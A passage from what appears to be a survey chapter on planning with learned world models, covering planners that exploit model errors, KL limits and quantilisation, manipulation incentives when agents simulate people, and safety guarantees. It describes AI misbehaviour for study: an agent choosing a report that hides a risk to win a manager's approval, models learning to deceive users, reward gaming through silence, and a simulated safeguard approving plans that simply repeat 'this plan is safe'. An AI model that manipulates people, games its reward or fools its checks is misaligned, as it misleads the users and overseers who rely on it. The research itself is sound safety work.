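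### More search, worse plans

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a Doom controller that failed in the real game because it exploited errors in the learned version. They reduced this exploitation by making the learned game more random, so a trick that relied on one particular error no longer worked every time. In 2019, Boney and colleagues showed a case in which the true reward fell as the planner kept searching, while the predicted reward stayed high.

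Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the same effect in recent models that predict features. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner uses CEM with 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. For 148 problems, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the model kept predicting that the plans would end closer to the goal. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round.

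The planner selected more on the model's errors at round 20 than at round 10. At round 10, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans showed up when they were carried out, but by round 20 only 44% did. The final predicted states looked realistic, so measures of how unusual a prediction is could not reliably separate good plans from bad ones.

Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%. The loss on the wall task also had an unusual cause, a mismatch in the training data between the stored positions and the images in how far each action moves the agent. The planner exploited this mismatch by choosing oversized actions. Further training on corrected positions cut the loss from 52% to 5%.

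Training a policy inside a video model can cause the same problem. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained one video model on successful human demonstrations with a robot arm. Its most common error was to show success where the real robot failed. When they trained a policy inside this model, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and success on the real robot fell. They trained another video model on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects by itself, including many slips, collisions and missed grasps. Training a policy inside that model raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. Varied data alone was not enough, since a model trained on unstructured human play was the worst at predicting how well policies would do.

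### A world with other players

In the navigation and robot tasks, only the agent made decisions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied settings where several actors decide and the model receives only a log of actions and observations. The first was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets to capture supply centres. The players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. From 33,279 human games without negotiation, the researchers kept the 99.7% that a rules engine reproduced exactly. The seven-player games supplied 940,000 transitions. The second setting was Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Its 79 million orders in 4,176 markets supplied 1.02 million transitions, each covering an hour by default.

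Ni and colleagues tested four models on predicting the exact next board in Diplomacy and whether a Polymarket price would rise, fall or stay the same. They prompted two GPT-6 models and fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each setting. The models saw everyone's next orders in half of the tests and only the agent's own in the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

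| Model | Boards, all orders known | Boards, own orders only | Prices, all orders known | Prices, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 20.8 | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| Simple baseline | 51.1 | 7.7 | 68.8 | 61.4 |

The Diplomacy baseline assumes that every order it knows about succeeds, and the Polymarket baseline is a set of decision trees trained on far more data. Not knowing the other actors' orders mattered less for predicting prices, partly because the agent's own large orders often moved the price.

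More training data taught the models the rules of Diplomacy but not how to predict opponents' orders. After training on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B reached 93.8% accuracy when it was given all the orders and 24.4% when it wasn't. Some of this uncertainty may be unavoidable, since the orders are secret. Accuracy was only 24.7% even when DipNet, a program trained on many more human games, predicted the opponents' orders and the rules engine computed the result.

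The researchers then ran the models on their own predictions for five steps and scored how many units were in the right place. With all orders known, Qwen3-8B scored 94.1 out of 100, compared with 97.9 when it received the true board at each step. With only the agent's orders known, it scored 55.4, compared with 86.5 when it received the true board. In Polymarket, the fine-tuned models forecast a price 24 hours ahead more accurately in one step than by predicting hour by hour.

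The rules engine also allowed tests of actions that nobody had taken. When a change to the agent's orders made no difference to the real board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time. Giving it the opponents' orders cut this to 29.4%. Without them, the model could assume different opponents' orders for each option and wrongly attribute the resulting change to the agent's action. The GPT-6 models did worse with the extra information, partly because they often gave different answers to the same prompt.

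Plans succeeded much more often inside the models than in the real game. An agent succeeded if it ended ten phases with at least as many supply centres as it started with. In the real game, it succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting boards. When Qwen3-8B simulated the game given only the agent's orders, the agent succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the same orders worked only 42.2% of the time in the real game. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 83.6% and 39.8%. The models overestimated how often the agent would succeed, and the agent could not adjust its replayed orders to the real board. The optimiser's curse can't explain this gap, because the agent followed DipNet's fixed policy and did not search for orders that the model rated highly.

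In a separate test, the agent did choose among several sets of orders in each movement phase, picking the one with the best predicted board. When the model was given the opponents' orders, having more candidates helped, and with ten the agent did nearly as well as with the rules engine. Without those orders, the predicted gain of the chosen set kept rising as the number of candidates grew, up to 32, but the real gain did not. The optimiser's curse produces this pattern when a model's predictions don't distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

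Imagined games were still useful for training. A policy that imitated the agent's orders in 1,000 successful real games succeeded from 47.5% of 200 starting boards. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, about the same as adding 1,000 real ones (54.0%). A policy trained on 2,000 imagined games and no real ones reached only 47.5%. The model's errors probably affect imitation less because the orders come from DipNet, which plays sensibly even on a wrongly predicted board. The only selection was to keep the games that were successful in the model. All the opponents were copies of DipNet, so the results may not apply to human opponents, whom an agent could also try to manipulate.

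### Penalising uncertainty and limiting search

One remedy is to give uncertain predictions a lower score. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, trains a policy on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To see why this helps, let $J(p)$ be the true value of a plan $p$, let $\hat J(p)$ be the predicted value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than a known amount $U(p)$. If the planner picks the plan $\hat p$ with the highest $\hat J-U$, then for every other plan $p$

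$$J(\hat p)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat p)-U(\hat p)\;\ge\;\hat J(p)-U(p)\;\ge\;J(p)-2U(p)$$

The chosen plan is therefore nearly as good as any plan that the model predicts accurately. Certificates for single decisions use similar reasoning.

Penalizing uncertainty also makes the planner reject some good but unfamiliar actions. In the route example, subtracting two standard deviations (4 points) from every unfamiliar route cuts the chance of wrongly choosing one of the 100 unfamiliar routes from 99.9% to about 2%. But if one unfamiliar route were actually worth 10 points, the planner would miss it about five times in six. The penalty also depends on a good estimate of the error, and comparing the models in an ensemble won't reveal a mistake they all share.

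Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the wall task.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Standard search with a model trained on corrected data | 82% |

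The round-trip check, the researchers' own method, uses a small network to infer the action that would take the agent from each predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time, but it brought no significant gain where the standard planner already worked well, and in one such case the success rate fell from 67% to 52%. It therefore makes sense to test first whether a planner is selecting the model's mistakes, which requires carrying out some of its plans in a simulator.

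Stopping early is simpler, but engineers have to find the right stopping point, and the planner misses any good plans it would have found later. Stopping early helped less on a cube-moving task, where it raised success from 64% to 68%. Keeping actions within the familiar range lowered success on that task, because the planner could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence the model mispredicted.

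For video models, *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame segment is, and adjusts the policy's reward accordingly. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead starts some imagined rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, so that fewer errors build up before them. It also retrains the video model on new recordings once the policy has changed. With 2,500 real episodes for each set of tasks, average success in a simulated robot benchmark rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that also trained inside a video model. *WoVR* also had a better video model than the earlier method, so these two changes don't account for the whole difference. Retraining requires collecting more episodes with the real robot or simulator.

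### Staying close to past behaviour

The planner can also stay near the behaviour policy, meaning whatever chose the actions in the training data. The usual tool is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different one distribution is from another:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

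Here $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor that depends on its predicted reward:

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(a)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose people take some action once in 1,000 times, and the model wrongly rates it 5 points above everything else. The agent then takes it about 1% of the time with $\beta=2$, 13% with $\beta=1$, and 96% with $\beta=0.5$. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty, which protects against the model's errors but also prevents the agent from improving much on past behaviour.

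Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives a clearer limit. The agent ranks actions by predicted value and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the behaviour policy's probability, keeping the policy's relative weights. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the behaviour policy. If one human action in 10,000 is disastrous and $q$ is 1%, the agent chooses a disastrous action at most once in 100 times, however wrong the world model is. In return, the agent gives up anything much better than the best 1% of what people already do. The limit is much weaker if the agent quantilises each step separately. With $q$ at 10%, a sequence of ten actions could become $10^{10}$ times as likely, so it is safer to quantilise over whole plans.

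### When the behaviour policy is itself a prediction

Both methods need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which in practice engineers estimate with a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that staying close to such an imitator can still allow behaviour the people would never show. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will take the action about once in 1,000 times. Its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

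Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every possible program that could describe the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. For any program that describes the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until $E$ occurs and then pursues the agent's goal almost perfectly. Evidence from before $E$ can't tell the two apart, so the imitator has to give the second some weight. If it is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. After $E$, the agent can therefore switch to near-perfect pursuit of its goal at a total cost of

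$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\;\le\;\Delta\ \text{bits}$$

The number of bits required is small if both the event and the goal are simple to describe, and it does not increase with how long the agent then acts. A small allowance per step can easily cover it. For example, 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10,000 bits over a million tokens. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. If the agent's goal is slightly wrong, pursuing it almost perfectly could be disastrous.

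Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in a real language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A fixed KL limit for the whole conversation kept it close to the original Mixtral model. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used much of its KL allowance early on to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used little more. Even under the tighter limit, another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations 84.7% of the time. The experiment shows that a KL limit can permit behaviour that would be very rare among real teachers. The silence was not catastrophic, though, and the experiment does not show that near-perfect pursuit of a goal is always simple to describe.

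They propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible descriptions of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true description is among them, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent close to the person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. This approach requires people to be available, although the requests become rarer over time, and limits how far the agent can surpass human behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

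## Planning against simulated people and the incentive to manipulate

An agent that works with people has to predict how they will respond. If it needs someone's approval, the person's answer is part of the next state, and the planner can compare messages by the answers a model predicts. The Diplomacy tests showed that other players' decisions are hard to predict, and that wrong predictions can make plans look better than they are. Accurate predictions cause a different problem, because the planner may find that a misleading message is the most likely to win someone over.

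### Predicting a person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 real American adults. Each participant spoke with an AI voice interviewer for two hours and completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers gave a language model information about one participant at a time and asked it to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The table shows results from the November 2026 version of the study.

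| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller open model, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

People gave the same answer twice 79.5% of the time, so that is a fairer standard for the simulations than 100%. The simulations built from interviews scored 69.4%, which is 87% of that standard. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports 85% for an earlier version of the study. That figure is also relative to people's own consistency and does not mean that 85% of the answers were correct.

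The simulations were worse at predicting what people do. Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of economic choices that affected participants' pay, and the simulated people remained too rational in economic games. Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulations distort overall results, such as exaggerating the effects of experiments. Combining interviews with surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulation and the real answers.

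*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict human choices, using records of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. On average, the resulting model, also called Centaur, assigned a probability of 64% to the choices made by people left out of training, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56% for Llama without fine-tuning. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported losses.) Centaur also kept its lead when an experiment had a new cover story or an extra option.

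A model can predict the next choice well and still produce unrealistic rollouts. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds reverse halfway through. A sensible player mostly repeats the previous choice, so a model that always predicts a repeat is usually right. But if that model plays the game, it never switches machines. When Centaur played on its own, some runs also failed to adapt to the reversal. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's exploration in the same game was human-like, so the two teams disagree about how well it simulates a whole session.

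Other assessments of Centaur are also mixed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, consider its understanding of instructions a fundamental limitation. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to people.

### Predicting what a message changes

A planner that compares two messages needs to know how differently a person would respond to them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether realistic simulated answers give good estimates of that difference. Their main data came from an experiment that tested 11 interventions meant to influence views and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each person's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' average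 error was 24 to 26 points, close to the 23 to 24 points of two simple regressions fitted to human data. But they misjudged the average effect of an intervention by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions did.

Making the simulated answers more realistic did not solve this. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. The models also tied behaviour too closely to attitudes. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A planner using such a model could wrongly expect that changing someone's opinion with a message would also change their behaviour. All three models were small and are now fairly old, so current ones may do better.

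*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out a condition, from work by Perkowski, for trusting a simulated comparison. Suppose each simulated response equals the real one plus an error specific to the person, an error $\beta_m$ specific to the message $m$, and random noise. On average, the predicted difference between messages 1 and 0 is then

$$\hat\tau=\tau+(\beta_1-\beta_0)$$

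where $\tau$ is the true difference. Errors about the person cancel out, but errors about the messages cancel only if they are equal. A simulator that overrates confident wording, for example, could rank two reports wrongly.

### Searching over conversations

CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, including the negotiation between players. It uses the board and the conversation to predict every player's moves. A planning algorithm then refines these predictions and chooses CICERO's moves, along with moves it predicts its partners will agree to. A language model writes messages that fit this plan, and filters remove those that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken CICERO's position. In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the human average. Its designers trained it to describe its plans honestly, but it replanned as the game went on and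 could break an agreement that had fit its earlier plan.

GDP-Zero (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan the conversation itself, whereas CICERO mainly searches over moves in the game. In its main test, GDP-Zero tries to persuade someone to donate to charity. A language model suggests tactics, such as an emotional appeal, and writes the messages. It also simulates the other person's replies and estimates whether that person would donate. Since a person might reply to the same tactic in several ways, the tree stores only the sequence of tactics, and the search generates new replies each time it revisits a sequence. In one comparison, evaluators preferred GDP-Zero's replies to ChatGPT's up to 59% of the time, and people who talked to it rated it as more persuasive than ChatGPT.

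Engineers can also train a policy on simulated people, so that it doesn't have to search during the conversation. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A model playing the prosecution tries to persuade a simulated court, and the court's way of updating its beliefs varies. One of their rules, from the economist David Grether, can be written in terms of the odds of guilt:

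$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

With both exponents equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. Suppose the court starts with a 20% probability of guilt, or odds of 0.25, and hears evidence four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1, or a 50% probability. A court that underreacts to evidence, with $\beta=0.5$, reaches only 33%, while one that overreacts, with $\beta=1.5$, reaches 67%. Small models trained on a variety of such courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian ones. The gain also appeared when the models had to persuade GPT-5-mini, but that doesn't show it would carry over to people.

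### How a misleading report can score best

Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for a project, and approval is worth 10 points. The agent correctly predicts that an honest report, which includes the main risk, would win approval 60% of the time, and that a selective report, which leaves the risk out, would win it 90% of the time. The honest report has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points and the selective one 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent picks the selective report, even though nobody asked it to mislead the manager.

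The planner computes

$$J(m)=10\sum_b P(b\mid m)\,P(\text{approval}\mid b)$$

where $m$ is the report and $b$ is what the manager believes after reading it. The report affects the reward by changing the manager's belief. To see how much of the selective report's score comes from this change, keep the manager's response at its honest-report value of 60%, whichever report the agent sends. Both reports are then worth 6 points. The selective report's whole lead of 3 points came from what it led the manager to believe.

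*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of incentive using a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something, such as a belief, if a path runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. The agent may not act on this incentive, because its model may be too poor or its search too limited to find a way. The incentive also depends on how much influence the agent has and how far ahead it plans. For example, a recommender system can't make a user addicted in one step, but it might over many.

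### Competing definitions of manipulation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, even though the manager example seems clear. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues say an AI system manipulates a person when the person responds in a way that benefits the system because it bypassed their reasoning, gave them a faulty belief or other mental state, or put them under pressure. The system doesn't have to intend any of this. The selective report fits the definition, since it wins approval by leaving the manager with a false picture of the risk, but a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions might fit it too.

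Carroll and colleagues instead identify four properties that a definition could include, and find a difficulty with each:

- **Incentive:** Training or planning rewards the influence. But a system can have an incentive without acting on it, and can mislead someone by accident.
- **Intent:** The system's behaviour reflects some reasoning about how to achieve its objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this.
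- **Covertness:** The person doesn't know how the system is influencing them. But few people fully understand any AI system they use.
- **Harm:** The influence leaves the person worse off, which often depends on political or moral judgements.

An explicit planner makes intent easier to check. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is intended if the agent had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them according to the agent's own world model and goals. Engineers can read a planner's options and their predicted results from its search. If the record shows that the agent predicted 60% approval for the honest report and 90% for the selective one, then chose the selective one, that choice meets the definition. A language model that writes a selective report without an explicit search leaves no such record.

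*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation differently, as a system covertly steering a person toward an objective hidden from them. The selective report may not meet this definition if the manager knows that the agent's objective is to get approval, even though the omitted risk is hidden from the manager.

The definitions are hardest to apply when a person's preferences change. A mathematics tutor is supposed to change what a student believes, and may also teach the student to enjoy the subject. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person can consent to such influence, and that a tutor who had none would be useless. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, because people change anyway and often benefit. Comparing them with how they would have changed without the AI system requires deciding what would have replaced it.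 For a news feed, that could be posts in order of date, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

### Evidence on persuasion and manipulation

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to deceive or manipulate users when this earned better feedback. This is some of the clearest evidence that models can learn to manipulate people without being asked to. Even when only 2% of the users were open to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behave well with everyone else, so an average over all users could hide the problem. Adding safety training or filtering the data with another model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The study shows what the training rewarded, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how real users would have reacted.

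A model can also be persuasive without planning around a person's beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, introduced a game called MindGames to separate this planning from persuasiveness. A persuader wants a listener to choose one of three proposals. The listener lacks four facts about the proposals. It chooses the proposal the persuader wants if it learns a particular two of them, but a different one if it learns all four, so the persuader has to be selective, like the agent with the report. The persuader can see what the listener knows and values in one version of the game, and has to ask in the other. The listener is a program that responds only to relevant facts.

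OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the games when it could see this information, compared with 22% for people. When the information was hidden, people won 29% of the games and o1-preview won fewer. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the newer model o3 and then replaced the program with human listeners. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

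| Listener | o3, information hidden | People, information hidden | o3, information visible | People, information visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to find out what the listener knew and wanted, yet it did at least as well as people at persuading human listeners. It managed this with few questions and many facts. When listeners had assigned values and the information was hidden, o3 asked fewer than one question for every two games. The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. This suggests that o3 succeeded through general rhetoric, or because human listeners were more cooperative, and not by working out what each listener believed.

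Success at persuasion was not evidence of manipulation either, because listeners with assigned values almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. The human tests were also small. The researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly because listeners' first choices didn't match their assigned or stated values. One result for o3 rests on only 18 games, and o3's lead over people with hidden information could be chance.

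Showing o3 the listener's beliefs had a large effect in MindGames. A planning agent with a good simulation of a person, or a long record of their conversations, starts with some of the information that o3 failed to collect. Adding a world model and search could therefore turn general persuasive skill into planned manipulation. MindGames did not test that combination, and o3 is far from the strongest model of late 2026.

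*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models, including newer ones, in 1,000 conversations each. GPT-4o plays a user who wants advice or emotional support, and another copy of GPT-4o scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics. Four models had total scores above 30, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 did not, although it was among the most capable models tested, so more capable models don't always score higher. The more common tactics included flattering feedback and hiding intentions, and no model flatly denied facts.

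Higher total scores were associated with less resistance from the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89), but deliberately holding back ability, one of the three most common tactics, was associated with slightly more resistance. The judge also assessed the assistant's private reasoning, so the scores measure more than what the user saw. Yue and colleagues found that both harmful and harmless instructions strongly affected DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics. A high score may therefore reflect the goal in the prompt as much as a stable tendency of the model.

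Tests on real people show that language models can influence beliefs, and that people differ widely in how they respond. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue against participants' views and asked participants after each message how much they agreed with a claim. In one analysis, 44 people barely changed their views, while another 40 shifted by an average of 0.44 on a normalised scale. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites evidence that agents with hidden incentives can change users' beliefs while giving everyday advice, at least in the short term. Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit such differences, and a planner with an accurate model of each person could do the same by search.

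### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

One remedy is to make the recalculation from the manager example the agent's actual objective, which Farquhar and colleagues call a path-specific objective. Engineers choose a "delicate" part of the person's state, such as beliefs or moods, and the agent plans as though its actions did not affect that part. If the simulator is a language model, they could show the simulated manager the honest report regardless of which report the agent plans to send. Both reports then earn 6 points, so the selective one has no advantage.

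This objective removes a reason for the planner to mislead the manager, but it doesn't reward informing them. If the honest report takes extra work that subtracts 1 point, it is worth 5 points and the selective report is worth 6, so the planner still sends the selective one. The objective also makes the agent plan with predictions that can be wrong. Suppose ordering materials early subtracts 3 points and adds 6 if the manager approves. If an honest report leads to a 60% chance of approval, ordering early is worth 0.6 × 6 − 3 = 0.6 points. But if engineers fix the predicted chance at its value with no report, say 20%, the planner expects to lose 1.8 points and doesn't order. Engineers must choose this baseline carefully. They also have to separate beliefs from everything else the agent may affect, and Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system's internal concepts may not separate them the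 same way.

Another remedy lets the agent predict its influence accurately but subtracts a penalty for the change it causes. Carroll proposed a version for recommender systems that compares users' preferences with an estimate of how they would have changed without the system. In the manager example, let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the change in the probability of approval, starting from 20% with no report:

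| Action | Reward before penalty | Penalty | Total if λ = 5 | Total if λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest report | 6 | 0.4λ | 4 | 0 |
| Selective report | 9 | 0.7λ | 5.5 | −1.5 |

The planner prefers the selective report when $\lambda$ is below 10 and prefers to send nothing when $\lambda$ is above 10. The honest report is never the single best choice. A penalty that grows with the square of the change would favour the honest report for some values of $\lambda$, but only because its effect is moderate. Such a penalty would also discourage an honest warning that rightly changes someone's mind. Using the honest report's effect as the baseline for measuring change avoids this problem, but someone must then decide what an honest report would contain.

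### Shorter horizons and outside judges

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with manipulation that takes several steps. At each step, an overseer judges how useful the action seems for the future, and training rewards the agent according to that judgement, without giving it credit for what happens later. Suppose the agent could spend a week flattering the manager, which loses it 1 point but raises an honest report's chance of approval from 60% to 80%. If approval is worth 10 points, an ordinary planner would flatter the manager, since 8 − 1 = 7 is more than 6. Under MONA, training rewards flattery only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

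MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step, such as a clickbait headline that benefits the system with one click. If the manager is also the overseer and knows only what is in the report, they will still approve the selective report more often, so the overseer needs information from outside the agent's message. MONA also limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance, so it may miss good plans that nobody understands yet. Long-term incentives can also return if developers keep adjusting the system to improve its eventual results. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation even in recommender systems that optimise short-term measures.

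The planner could instead ask a simulated person whom the agent has not influenced. Before the agent writes to the manager, a separate simulation of the manager would receive the full facts, including the plan to leave out the risk, and say whether the agent should go ahead. This judges the plan by the manager's existing values, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related idea, asking real users in advance how they want a system to affect them, such as how much time they want to spend on it, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change.

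An uninfluenced person is not always the best judge. Someone who has never studied mathematics may not see the value of a course they would later be glad to have taken. Following their current judgement protects them from unwanted changes but can prevent them from learning. The simulated manager also needs a description of the plan, and if the agent writes it, the agent can be selective there too.

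### Simulated approval as a target for search

Even with a fair description, the simulated judge makes errors, so the optimiser's curse applies to its approval as it does to any other predicted reward. Moore, Goodman and colleagues' persuasion study gives an example of such errors. It compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the repetition moved an ordinary language model playing a person by 0.076 more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation, the arguments moved the simulated person by 0.003 and the repetition by 0.89.

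The researchers also compared the naive persuader with five leading language models. It came second when an ordinary language model played the listener, and first when that model's prompt also described how the listener's beliefs were connected. A planner that searched for approval from either listener might well settle on simply repeating a claim. A real manager would probably ignore such a message, so the planner would have found a weakness in the simulator instead of a good report. If the simulated person were a safeguard, repeating "this plan is safe" might get a bad plan approved.

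Moore, Goodman and colleagues built a simulator that resists this trick. A language model breaks each message into claims, which are used to update a network of probabilities for related beliefs. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. The naive persuader ranked last with this simulated listener. An AI judge rated the simulator's conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), compared with 65 for the ordinary language model. But the simulator was hardly better than the ordinary model at matching how real people's beliefs changed (average error of 0.143 versus 0.145). Resisting one crude tactic also doesn't show that it would resist a planner that tries thousands of messages.

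A more accurate simulator gives fewer false approvals, but it also helps a planner find messages that would mislead real people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues recommend pairing any use of such simulators for optimisation with safeguards such as human oversight and tests for deception. Those tests need to include the messages the planner selects.

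## What a safety guarantee assumes about the world model

Tests cover only the plans that someone has tried. For an agent that could do serious damage, engineers would prefer a guarantee such as "no plan that passes the check reaches a forbidden state". An explicit planner makes this possible in principle, because a program can check each plan before the agent carries it out. But the program checks what the world model predicts the plan will do, so the guarantee holds in the real world only if the predictions are right.

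### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose an agent manages a company's files, and any state in which the last copy of a customer's file is gone is forbidden. The agent plans to free some space by deleting a folder. The world model predicts that a second copy will remain on the backup disk. The safety check correctly applies the rule to this prediction, so the plan passes. But the "backup" is a shortcut to the original folder, and the deletion destroys the only copy.

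*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds guarantees from three components. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, the world model predicts what the agent's output would do, and the verifier shows that the output meets the specification according to the model. The specification could omit a requirement, for example by requiring that a backup copy exist but not that it be uncorrupted. The verifier could have a bug. The guarantee also assumes that the world model matches reality wherever the specification depends on it, and no proof within the model can establish this.

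Verifiers also differ in what they can prove. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of proof: that something never happens, that its probability stays below some number, and that an estimate approaches the right answer as computation increases. The last is the weakest, since the estimate may still be wrong when the agent has to act.

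### Shields and constrained planners

A shield is a safety filter that uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions. A classical shield first finds the safe states, from which the agent can avoid forbidden states forever, whatever happens. It then allows only actions whose every possible outcome is a safe state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this ensures safety within the assumed model. A classical shield also never interferes with an agent that already avoids every risk. But it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to an unsafe state, which can rule out most useful actions.

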